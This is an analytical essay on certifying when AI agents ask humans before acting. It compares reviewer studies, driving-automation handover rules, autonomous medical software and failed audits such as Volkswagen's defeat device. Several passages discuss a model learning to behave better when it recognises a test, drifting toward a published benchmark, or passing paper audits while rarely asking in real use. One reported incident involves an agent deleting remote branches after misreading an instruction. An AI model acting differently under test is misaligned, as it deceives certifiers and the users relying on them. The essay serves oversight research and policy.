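The study by Hossain and colleagues is the best evidence against a blanket version of Green's claim, because it shows that reviewers' skill depends heavily on what they see. In one scenario, the user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The file name and recipient look fine, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to object.

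When volunteers saw only a short description of the next step, they approved 55.0 per cent of unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action cut this to 43.3 per cent, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log cut it to 32.5 per cent. A screen that also included the combined consequence lowered it to 24.2 per cent, although this last drop could be due to chance. With that screen, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (85.8 per cent instead of 91.7).

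The reviewers were small groups of unpaid volunteers, and every other request they saw was unsafe. Even so, they approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests on the best screen. The study supports Green's view that lawmakers shouldn't assume reviewers are skilled. But it suggests that developers can improve reviewers' skill by changing the screen, and that auditors can measure the improvement.

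### When a stricter duty lets more errors through

Suppose the office agent has some doubt about 100 actions a day, five of which would be mistakes. A strict rule makes it ask about all 100. A looser rule lets it ask about only the 20 it is least sure of, which include four of the five mistakes. The reviewer catches 90 per cent of the mistakes when checking 20 actions a day, but only 50 per cent when checking 100.

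| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 100 | 20 |
| Mistakes among them | 5 | 4 |
| Mistakes the reviewer catches | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Mistakes that go through | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The strict rule lets through more mistakes even though the agent asks about every one of them. Auditors who checked only the agent would wrongly conclude that the strict rule lets through fewer, because they would find no under-asking under it and a 20 per cent rate under the looser rule. At 33 seconds per request, the reviewer would also spend 55 minutes on the strict rule's 100 requests, compared with 11 minutes on the looser rule's 20.

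The looser rule is better only if the agent can tell which of its guesses are doubtful. Its 20 requests must include at least three of the five mistakes, because catching 90 per cent of two stops fewer mistakes than catching half of five. If the agent picked 20 actions at random, they would include one mistake on average, and about four of the five would go through.

The 90 and 50 per cent figures are assumptions, and real reviewers may be much worse. At the rates from Anthropic's experiment, and if half of the strict rule's mistakes arrived early in the day and half after the fiftieth request, the reviewer would catch about 0.55 mistakes a day under the strict rule and 0.7 under the looser one. More than four of the five mistakes would go through under either rule. At that level of attention, improving the screen would matter more than changing the number of requests.

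Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a more gradual decline, using 125 sample actions. The simulated reviewer makes no errors up to a set number of requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, to a minimum of 20 per cent. When that number was 50, the fewest dangerous actions went ahead if the system referred 72 per cent of all actions to the reviewer. In that case 22 per cent of the dangerous actions went ahead, compared with 39 per cent when the system referred everything. Turan says that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people.

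Yan's experiment suggests that fewer requests may not always mean better review. One group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then received about 11 requests each, while another group decided on all 18 actions. When a request went beyond the task, the rule-setting group approved it 66.8 per cent of the time, compared with 40.3 per cent for the other group. People may have trusted the requests that came through because they had set the rules themselves. However, the comparison is not fully random, because Yan assigned the later recruits only to the rule-setting group, and 18 requests are probably too few to tire anyone.

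Anthropic advises policymakers not to require human approval of every action because, it says, this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but the arithmetic supports its advice. Limiting unnecessary requests protects the reviewer's attention as well as the user's patience, so a certifier should treat such a limit as a safety requirement. The certifier also needs to test reviewers at the volume of requests they will face in practice.

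### What usage logs leave out

A developer's logs can record each question, the answer, the time the user took and every interruption, but not a question the agent should have asked and didn't. Anthropic's separate list of internal incidents includes one in which an agent deleted remote branches, which are versions of code on a shared server, because it had misread an instruction. That session would look trouble-free in a count of questions. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent of interruptions, so interruptions reveal some of these gaps, but only where the user noticed in time.

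Even for the requests they record, logs don't show whether the user decided well. If a user refuses 30 of 1,000 requests, the log looks the same whether 30 or 200 should have been refused. Time stamps help a little, because an approval half a second after a long list appears suggests that nobody read it. Laux and Ruschemeier recommend such records for expert review, but they warn that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias and that often nobody knows what the right decision was. Preferences are especially hard to review, because a quick yes may come from someone who knew exactly what they wanted.

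The developer also chooses which figures to publish. In August, Anthropic reported serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of sessions with the automated check. It counted only sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. The comparison was not randomised, so the two groups may have been doing different work. OpenAI says the ratios in its snapshot depend on the environment and settings. Both companies published their figures while promoting features that reduce interruptions. Collections of user complaints have a different bias because they include only problems that somebody reported.

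An auditor with access to the full logs could avoid some of this selection by randomly sampling sessions in which the agent asked nothing. They could then show those users what the agent did and ask which decisions they would have wanted to make themselves. The answers, like any approval given afterwards, would probably be too favourable to the agent, but they would give a minimum estimate of how often it failed to ask.

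## Cars and medical devices already certified to hand over to a human

Auditors can't tell from an office agent's logs which questions it should have asked, partly because nobody specified in advance when it should ask. Makers of some cars and medical devices must specify when the product will hand over to a human before they can sell it, and regulators base their approval partly on how it does so. These approvals are the closest existing example of certifying that a system defers to humans, although the systems are uncertain about facts, such as whether the lane markings continue or a lung is healthy, rather than about what people want.

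### Ten seconds to take the wheel

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping, which steers, brakes and accelerates without further input from the driver. The system works only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The first version limited the system to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

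The regulation calls a handover a "transition demand", and it works like this:

1. The system detects that it needs the driver. For an event it knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must make the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. For a surprise, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must make the demand on detection.
2. It warns the driver with a light and with a sound or vibration. It suspends whatever the driver was doing on the car's own screens and keeps driving.
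3. After four seconds at the latest, it makes the warning stronger.
4. The driver takes over. Taking hold of the wheel is enough only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example from a gaze directed at the road or the mirrors.
5. If the driver doesn't respond, the system begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. It switches on the hazard lights, aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s², and stops in the safest place it can reach. The car then stays there until someone moves it manually.

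A severe failure is the exception, because the system may then start the manoeuvre at once.

These figures determine how far ahead the car has to plan. At 130 km/h it travels about 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s². If it holds its speed while it waits for the driver, it must make the demand at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres is enough.

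When a collision is imminent, the system must brake or steer by itself because there is no time to hand over to the driver. It may also delay a driver's attempt to switch it off until the danger has passed. Similarly, an office agent that notices it is deleting the wrong records should stop before asking a human what to do.

The car must also check that someone is there to take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the system must make a transition demand. It must also watch for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it has not detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it makes a transition demand.

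A driver who falls asleep could therefore go unnoticed for 30 seconds, sleep through 15 seconds of warnings, and then have at least ten more seconds to respond. At 130 km/h the car covers about two kilometres in that time. The allowance is generous, but the car is driving itself throughout. The equivalent check for an office agent would be to confirm, before starting a long job, that somebody is reading the mailbox it sends questions to.

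### What the examiners test and what they read

Regulation 157 requires the manufacturer to declare the types of situation in which the car will hand over to the driver. It specifies some triggers itself, such as an unbuckled belt, the wrong kind of road, or a data recorder that has stopped working. None of these triggers is a level of confidence, so an examiner can unbuckle the belt and see what the car does without knowing anything about its internal estimates.

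A declared list is useful only if it is complete and the car can recognise what is on it. The UK government's *Assessment of ALKS against the Monitoring & Control Tests* (2021) describes the evidence an approval would provide under the original version of the regulation.

| What the car must do | Audit of safety documents | Physical test or check | Road drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer and control its speed | Yes | Yes | No |
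| Avoid collisions that a careful driver could avoid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Treat other road users considerately | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid causing a collision, including when the driver ignores a handover | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obey traffic rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recognise that it is outside the conditions it was designed for | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row is the closest to an agent noticing its own uncertainty, and it has no physical test. Examiners can drive to the end of a motorway to see whether the car reacts, but they can't produce fog or make a load fall off a lorry at will, so they rely on the manufacturer's documents for most of the declared list. The ten-second rule is much easier to check, because an examiner only needs to ignore the demand and time the car's response.

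Where engineers could agree on the physics, the regulation is very exact. When another car cuts in more slowly than the automated one is travelling, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision if the time to impact is longer than

*v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where *v* is the difference in speed. With a difference of 36 km/h, or 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds. A crash after a cut-in that left 1.3 seconds is a failure, while one after a cut-in that left one second need not be. There is no comparable formula for how sure the system must be that it can still see the lane markings.

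The UK government also noted that a car that stops in its lane endangers the traffic behind it. It proposed making drivers legally responsible for responding to a transition demand, the car's signal to take over driving. The manufacturer would be responsible for making sure the car issues that demand properly.

### Driverless cars and the move to a safety case

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two broader instruments, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. They apply to any feature that does all of the driving within conditions the manufacturer specifies, from a motorway pilot to a taxi with no driver. They differ mainly in legal effect. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including Japan and the EU members, and those countries recognise each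 other's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China may or may not turn into national law.

The new UN rules for driverless vehicles, Regulation 185, can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month.

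The new rules change what a manufacturer has to prove. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, and more on the company's safety management system, monitoring of the cars in use, and a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global regulation contained no quantitative performance requirements, only general ones, such as that the system's driving must not cause a collision.

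The breadth of the rules probably explains much of this. Regulation 157 covers one function on one kind of road, so its drafters could agree on a few critical manoeuvres and a number of seconds. No single set of tests would suit both a motorway driving system and a taxi in a crowded city centre. Sidley adds that the text has to work both in Europe, where authorities approve a model before sale, and in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

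The fallback rules distinguish features that rely on a person to take over from features that don't. A car using either kind may have to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the counterpart of the stop that ends a minimum risk manoeuvre. According to a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules specify when the car must reach this condition, but not how or exactly where. The car would normally be stationary with the parking brake on, and could be in its lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking space.

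Some governments already want more detail. For a meeting in October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises. Several resemble provisions already in Regulation 157.

| | Regulation 157 | Proposed for the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger warning | After four seconds at the latest | If the user is not re-engaging within an expected time |
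| Screens | Suspended when the transition demand begins | Suspended when the handover procedure begins |
| User's readiness | Attentive, judged by gaze or head movement | Also physically able to operate the controls, and responding appropriately |
| No adequate response | Manoeuvre to a stop, after at least ten seconds | Fallback to a safe state once the time available has run out |

These are partly requests for clarification, so the adopted text may already imply some of them. But the same group pointed out that the text doesn't clearly define when a handover initiated by the system begins, so two manufacturers could measure the driver's response time from different moments. The UK listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision.

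Monitoring has similar definition problems. A proposal from the engineering body SAE, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), notes that manufacturers must report a car that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place. The same gap could let an office agent stop halfway through deleting a customer list and record a safe stop.

The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) made a more basic objection in its comments on the draft. The rules require a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and Consumer Reports argued that this benchmark is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. It also warned that, without independent review, a safety case could let the manufacturer alone decide that its product is safe. It wanted companies to report whether the car had asked someone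 to intervene or had used remote assistance. It also wanted them to report miles driven, because a crash count means little without the mileage.

That objection would apply more strongly to agents. People broadly agree on what a crash is, so a weak safety case for a car will eventually show up in the accident figures. But if an agent keeps misreading what its users want, many of them will correct the result or never notice.

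Driverless cars can also send a question to someone outside the car. A UK paper for the October meeting distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person supplies information while the system keeps driving, from remote driving, in which the person takes control. This is the same as the distinction between a clarification request and a handover. The paper suggests that future rules might cover what a car should do when expected remote help doesn't come.

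### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Handover is simpler for medical software than for cars, because the software doesn't have to control a moving vehicle until a human takes over. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received its European certificate in 2022, in a risk class that requires assessment by a notified body. It writes reports by itself for chest X-rays that it is highly confident are normal, and leaves all others to radiologists.

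Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested the software in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Three specialist chest radiologists provided the reference diagnosis. The study used old images, so the software's decisions did not affect any patient's care.

| Reference diagnosis | Software confident it is normal | Left to a radiologist | Total |
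|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 120 | 309 | 429 |
| Abnormal | 10 | 1,090 | 1,100 |
| Total | 130 | 1,399 | 1,529 |

The software's sensitivity, the share of abnormal images it did not clear, was 99.1 per cent. It missed one of 617 critical abnormalities, a sensitivity of 99.8 per cent. The hospitals' original reports had identified 72.3 per cent of the abnormal images, though radiologists may leave out minor findings they consider irrelevant.

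The software cleared 130 X-rays, 120 of them correctly. The study counts only those 120 when it gives the share the software could report by itself as 7.8 per cent. Counting all 130, its coverage was 8.5 per cent. The other ten reports would have been wrong, an error rate of 7.7 per cent among the cases the software decided. The same table gives its sensitivity as 99.1 per cent, which sounds far better.

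The error rate is high largely because 72 per cent of these patients had something abnormal. If the software performed equally well at a clinic where only 20 per cent did, about 0.8 per cent of its own reports would be wrong. A certificate that gave only one of these figures could badly mislead a hospital, so the hospital needs to know the sensitivity, the coverage and the mix of patients.

ChestLink also defers far more often than it needs to, since it left 72 per cent of the normal images to a radiologist. Hospitals can accept this because their radiologists would otherwise read every image, so each image the software clears saves them work. People buy an office agent to do the job for them, so few would keep one that returned more than nine requests in ten.

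### Eye images that the software declines to read

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to look for diabetic eye disease without a specialist interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery photograph the patient's retinas. The software then advises a referral to an eye specialist, advises another test in a year, or reports that the images are too poor to use. Staff can retake poor images, if necessary after widening the pupils with drops.

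*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the authorisation, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. A specialist reading centre made the reference diagnoses from wider photographs and a scan of the retina, so it had more information than the software.

Abràmoff and colleagues used a separate measure, called imageability, to account for images the software couldn't read. The software gave a diagnosis for 819 of the 852 participants the reading centre could grade, or 96.1 per cent. The researchers calculated sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people the software correctly cleared) from only those 819. After an adjustment for how the trial recruited patients, sensitivity was 87.2 per cent and specificity was 90.7 per cent, against targets of 85 and 82.5 per cent set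 in advance.

Leaving out the other 33 people could have hidden a serious weakness. In the unadjusted figures, the software detected 173 of 198 people with the disease. If all 33 had been ill and gone home untreated, its sensitivity would have been 74.9 per cent, well below the target. If all 33 had been ill but the surgery had sent them to a specialist, sensitivity would have been 89.2 per cent. If all 33 had been healthy and the surgery had sent them to a specialist, specificity would have fallen from 89.5 to 85.0 per cent, which still meets the target.

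These are extreme cases, but they show why nobody can score a refusal without knowing what happens to the person afterwards. The trial reported refusals as a separate figure, which seems right for agents too if the certificate also states who handles the refused cases.

The trial's pass mark was also less strict than it looks. The 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so its lower bound was below the 85 per cent target. IDx-DR would have failed under the rule that Chatrath and colleagues used for hospital record systems, which requires the lower bound to clear the target. A regulator has to choose between these rules before the trial, because afterwards everyone will know which products would pass under each rule.

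### Whether a general-purpose agent meets the same conditions

**Each of these products does one narrow task.** Regulation 157 covers lane keeping on one type of road, ChestLink reads one kind of image, and IDx-DR checks for one disease. That allowed regulators to decide which mistakes mattered and to collect enough similar cases to count those mistakes. A general-purpose agent might both delete records and book flights, and good performance on one task would be little evidence of good performance on the other.

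A developer could narrow the task by seeking a certificate only for deletions in one brand of database. This would help with permissions and technical facts, because the commands and their effects would be the same everywhere. It would help much less with preferences, because two companies running identical software can mean different things by "the customer records we no longer need".

**An external standard of truth.** The medical trials could compare the software with people who had more expertise or better images. Whether an X-ray shows a tumour doesn't depend on what the patient thinks, and if experts disagree, a later scan may settle the matter. The car can be judged by whether it collides with something. But no outside expert knows the employee's wishes better than the employee does, and there is no better test to check them against.

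Intentions that users write down before the test can serve as the reference diagnosis, but only for users who have already decided what they want.

Some triggers for handing over to a human are listed in advance, and checking for them is largely independent of the system's ability to drive or diagnose. A cheap sensor can detect an unbuckled seat belt even if the rest of the system fails to recognize what is happening on the road. Similarly, software can detect that a photograph of an eye is blurred without determining whether the eye is diseased.

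For an agent, a regulator could list triggers such as an irreversible command, a shared system or a missing approval, and simple software could detect most of them. Simple software couldn't detect that an instruction has two plausible meanings, because that takes the same understanding of language and of the office that the agent uses to interpret the instruction. If the agent wrongly assumes that "no longer need" can only mean closed accounts, it will miss the ambiguity and won't ask.

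ChestLink is the closest precedent because it hands over to a human based on its own confidence. Regulators could accept this because a trial with reference diagnoses can show how often it is confident but wrong. A developer could test an agent's confidence in its interpretations of what users want the same way, but only for users whose intentions are on record.

Car regulators may soon face a similar problem. Japan told the October meeting that some new driving systems use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions, which makes it hard to see how they reach a decision. Manufacturers may struggle to declare in advance which situations will make such a system hand over to a human.

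The certified cars and medical devices hand over to people with relevant training. ChestLink hands over to radiologists and IDx-DR to eye specialists, who are better at the task than the software needs to be. A driver has a licence, and the car checks that the driver is awake. But an employee asked by an AI office agent to approve a deletion may have had no training and may not know what would be lost.

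Unlike a radiologist, though, an employee asked about their own preferences needs no qualification to give an authoritative answer. They may not understand the consequences, but the agent can explain some of them in its question. The availability check would transfer easily, but the ten-second limit would not, because an agent with a question about old records can usually wait until the employee is free.

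All three products can also safely leave a task unfinished. The car can stop, an X-ray can wait in a queue, and a patient with blurred photographs can see a specialist next week. An agent that hasn't begun deleting records can also stop safely, since the records stay where they are. An agent halfway through moving records to a new system is more like a car stopped in a motorway lane, and a certifier would need to know in advance at which points it could safely stop.

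## Certification failures and what they changed

Even a precise requirement, such as a list of safe stopping points, protects nobody if the audit can't show whether products meet it. Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect when they were undergoing an emissions test. The auditor of PIP breast implants checked the company's procedures but not the implants, and New York City lets employers decide whether its law on hiring software covers them. In all three cases, someone other than the responsible auditor or agency exposed the problem.

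### Cars that recognised the test

European law limits cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of polluting gases. The Euro 6 limit for diesel cars is 80 milligrams per kilometre. National authorities must approve each new model before sale, and at the time they relied on a laboratory test. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019), the car ran on rollers for 20 minutes at an average of 34 km/h, at tightly controlled temperature and humidity.

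Software can easily recognise such a fixed routine. The US violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists the clues Volkswagen's software used to detect a test, including steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of NOx. Volkswagen admitted installing such software, known as a defeat device, in 11 million cars worldwide.

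Outside researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed the difference by driving diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. They found far more NOx than in the laboratory. Regulators then investigated, and on 18 September 2015 the EPA formally accused Volkswagen. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* lists cars from model years 2009 to 2015, so regulators had missed the software for about six years.

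European regulators had less excuse, because the European Commission's research centre had reported a large gap between laboratory and road emissions in 2011. The approval authorities still ran no checks for defeat devices. A European Parliament inquiry found that they and their testing firms did only the minimum the law required, and that fees for this work were a significant part of their income. Manufacturers chose the testing firm, usually hosted the test in their own laboratories, and could rehearse it many times before the official attempt. The developer of an office agent could likewise rehearse any certification test whose cases it had seen.

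### Testing on the road

The EU had started work on an on-road test before the scandal, and the scandal sped that work up. *Real Driving Emissions*, by the industry association AECC, dates the first package of rules to May 2015 and the first binding requirements for new types of car to September 2017. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) defines real driving emissions as those of a vehicle "under its normal conditions of use". In the test, a driver takes the car through a town, along country roads and onto a motorway in real traffic, with the measuring equipment on board.

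This seems to have worked fairly well. Euro 6 diesels had been emitting about 450 milligrams per kilometre on average, and the road test at first allowed 168. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car from 28 brands had passed it. The European Court of Auditors credits better exhaust treatment, which the cars needed to pass. But the test doesn't cover aggressive driving or temperatures below −7°C, and the auditors warn that manufacturers may design cars to be clean only within its limits. They suggest also testing some cars outside those limits.

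Since May 2016 manufacturers have also had to declare every strategy their software uses to control emissions, and failing to declare one is itself a breach. From 2020, national authorities had to test cars already on the market, but some samples are tiny. The auditors calculated that the Netherlands might check only three cars a year for emissions. If it picked them at random and all three passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

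The equivalent of a road test for the office agent would use real requests instead of a more convincing mock office. Some employees could write down what they intend and then make their requests during normal work, so the agent would have no sign that it was being tested. The auditor could hold each deletion until someone had compared it with the written intention, so the test wouldn't destroy anything. Like any test based on written intentions, this one would miss employees who hadn't yet decided what they wanted.

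### Passing a test without intending to cheat

Volkswagen designed its software deliberately, but a model may learn in training to behave better when it recognises a test, without its developer knowing. Some of the remedies for cars would therefore not work for agents. A developer cannot declare a strategy it doesn't know about, and although investigators can search a car's code for a defeat device, a model's weights contain no readable line of code telling it to ask first during a test.

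An AI developer would also be harder to punish. In the United States, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to crimes including conspiracy and paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine. Prosecutors could hardly show a conspiracy if nobody at the developer had planned or noticed the system's behaviour.

Official figures for carbon dioxide (CO2) are a closer parallel, because they became misleading largely without defeat devices. Between 2001 and 2016, the average CO2 emissions of new European cars fell by almost 31 per cent in official tests but by only 9 per cent on the road. The amount by which road emissions exceeded test emissions grew from 7 per cent to about 40 per cent. Some manufacturers exploited the old test's loose rules on details such as tyre pressure and brake adjustment, which improved the result without making the car much cleaner in use.

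An agent could drift in a similar way if its developer kept choosing whichever version did best on a published set of ambiguous requests. Each choice would look reasonable, but after a few years the agent might be excellent at spotting the kinds of ambiguity in the test and no better at spotting other kinds.

A road test can detect both fraud and drift because it measures the gap between laboratory and road emissions, whatever its cause. The EU rules also limit that gap. Under the final version of Euro 6, a diesel car may emit up to 1.43 times the laboratory limit on the road, a margin that allows for less accurate portable equipment. A standard for AI agents could similarly limit how much more often an agent fails to ask a human in real use than in the certification test, whether or not anyone intended the difference.

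### Checking the paperwork but not the implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants, which belong to the EU's highest risk class for medical devices. PIP had to involve a notified body, so it appointed the German testing company TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system (its procedures for designing, making and checking products). In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had used industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

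Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP had become insolvent, so she sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that its auditors would have discovered the wrong silicone if they had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices.

The case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to its press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the court held that the law at the time did not generally require a notified body to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But once a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, though it left national courts to decide whether patients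 can claim damages from them, as Palmer and Campbell explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017).

A duty that begins only when there is evidence is weak against concealment, since an auditor who reads only procedures is unlikely to find evidence that the product departs from them. The EU had recognised this problem before the ruling. The *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013* (2013) advised notified bodies to make surprise visits and test products from the production line. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which has applied since 2021, made such visits compulsory. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would relax that rule.

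| | 2013 recommendation | 2017 regulation | 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced audits | At least every third year | At least every five years | Only "for cause" |
| Routine surveillance audits | Every year | Every year | Every two years if there are no safety issues |
| Binding | No | Yes | Only if adopted |

The 2013 recommendation calls for at least two auditors to stay for at least a day. If they need a visa, the manufacturer should give them an invitation with the dates left blank, so that the visa application doesn't reveal when they are coming. Where relevant, they should also check whether the amount of approved raw material the company bought or made matches the number of finished products. At PIP, this check might have revealed that the company was buying too little approved silicone for the implants it sold.

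The 2017 regulation kept the comparison of quantities for the riskiest devices, where appropriate. It also requires the notified body to keep its plan for surprise audits secret from the manufacturer. If a sample doesn't match the approved design, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate.

The Commission has reasonable grounds for relaxing the rules. It found that compliance costs are high and often disproportionate in an industry where about 90 per cent of companies are small or medium-sized, and that manufacturers may withdraw useful devices. In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband, the association of German inspection bodies, warns that the proposal would largely abolish unannounced audits and endanger patients. The association's members earn money from audits, but their objection is still sound, because an audit "for cause" depends on someone noticing a problem first.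 According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the proposal was still open to change in September 2026.

The office agent could easily pass a review based only on documents. The developer could show the auditor a policy requiring the agent to ask about ambiguous deletions, a training plan and a record of internal tests. All of these could be genuine even if the version customers use rarely asks. Even for automated cars, examiners rely on documents to judge whether the system can recognise conditions it was not designed for.

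Testing an agent unannounced would be much cheaper than inspecting an implant factory unannounced. An auditor could open an ordinary customer account, send ambiguous requests, and compare the results with those of the certified version. But because each company can change the harness, auditors would need to sample installations as well as versions.

Auditors could also adapt the comparison of raw materials with finished products to AI agents. If an agent must get approval for every deletion, the number of records missing from the database should match the number on approved lists. If 5,000 records are gone and the approved lists cover only 3,000, the auditor knows that something is wrong with the other 2,000 without asking what anyone intended. This check would not catch a wrong list that an employee approved without reading.

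### A duty whose scope employers decide

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. Each year, an independent auditor must check each tool for race and sex bias. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants that they use the tool. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. In practice, the employer first decides whether its tool does so, usually without anyone outside seeing that decision.

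*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3 per cent). These figures are hard to interpret because an employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may not use the kind of tool the law covers, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every public audit from the law's first 16 months and found 116, with considerable difficulty.

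The published audits may also give too favourable a picture, because employers whose tools treat some groups badly have more reason than others to conclude that the law doesn't apply to them.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of its work. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance. A newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble when employers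 did not disclose that they used AI or post an audit.

So far the remedy has been a promise of better enforcement. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to most of the review's recommendations. Those changes should help it find employers who ignore the law. They will help less with employers who have privately decided that their software merely supports a human decision, because the department would have to learn how much weight recruiters give to the software's scores.

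A duty to defer when uncertain could leave even more to the regulated company's judgment. The developer might decide how much doubt counts as uncertainty, and a developer that required deferral only below 50 per cent confidence would have few cases to report and few apparent breaches. The company using the agent might argue that the duty doesn't apply because an employee approves each action, even if that employee approves everything. The duty would also never apply to an agent that classified every request as clear.

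Regulators could avoid much of this by defining the scope through facts an outsider can check, such as whether the product can delete records, make payments or send messages. They could also require a short filing from every company that sells or uses such a product, including those that claim an exemption. If New York had had a similar rule, each of the 373 employers in the students' survey without a published audit would have had to state whether it used a hiring tool and, if so, why the law did not cover it. Some might have lied, but investigators would have had a statement to check.

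## What current law, standards and company commitments require

The EU AI Act, like New York's hiring law, applies in full only to certain uses of software. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives credit assessment, recruitment, education and critical infrastructure as examples. An agent that tidies a customer database is probably not high-risk, but it probably would be if a company used it to rank job applicants. Even then, the Act's rules on oversight and accuracy would not require the agent to stop or ask when it is unsure what its user wants.

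### Human oversight under Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider (the company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

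The overseers must be able to do five things. The right-hand column below gives hypothetical examples of how the provider of a recruitment agent that never asks a human anything could still try to meet each requirement.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What the provider could offer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect faults | A manual of common misreadings and a live log |
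| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | A warning on the screen |
| Interpret its output correctly | A short explanation for each rejected applicant |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | A button that restores an applicant |
| Interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state | A stop button |

An authority might find some of these too weak. But every point of Article 14 concerns what a person can notice or do, and none depends on the agent recognising when it is uncertain. A provider meets the last point, for example, if the stop button works when somebody presses it. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot itself chooses to wait for the human.

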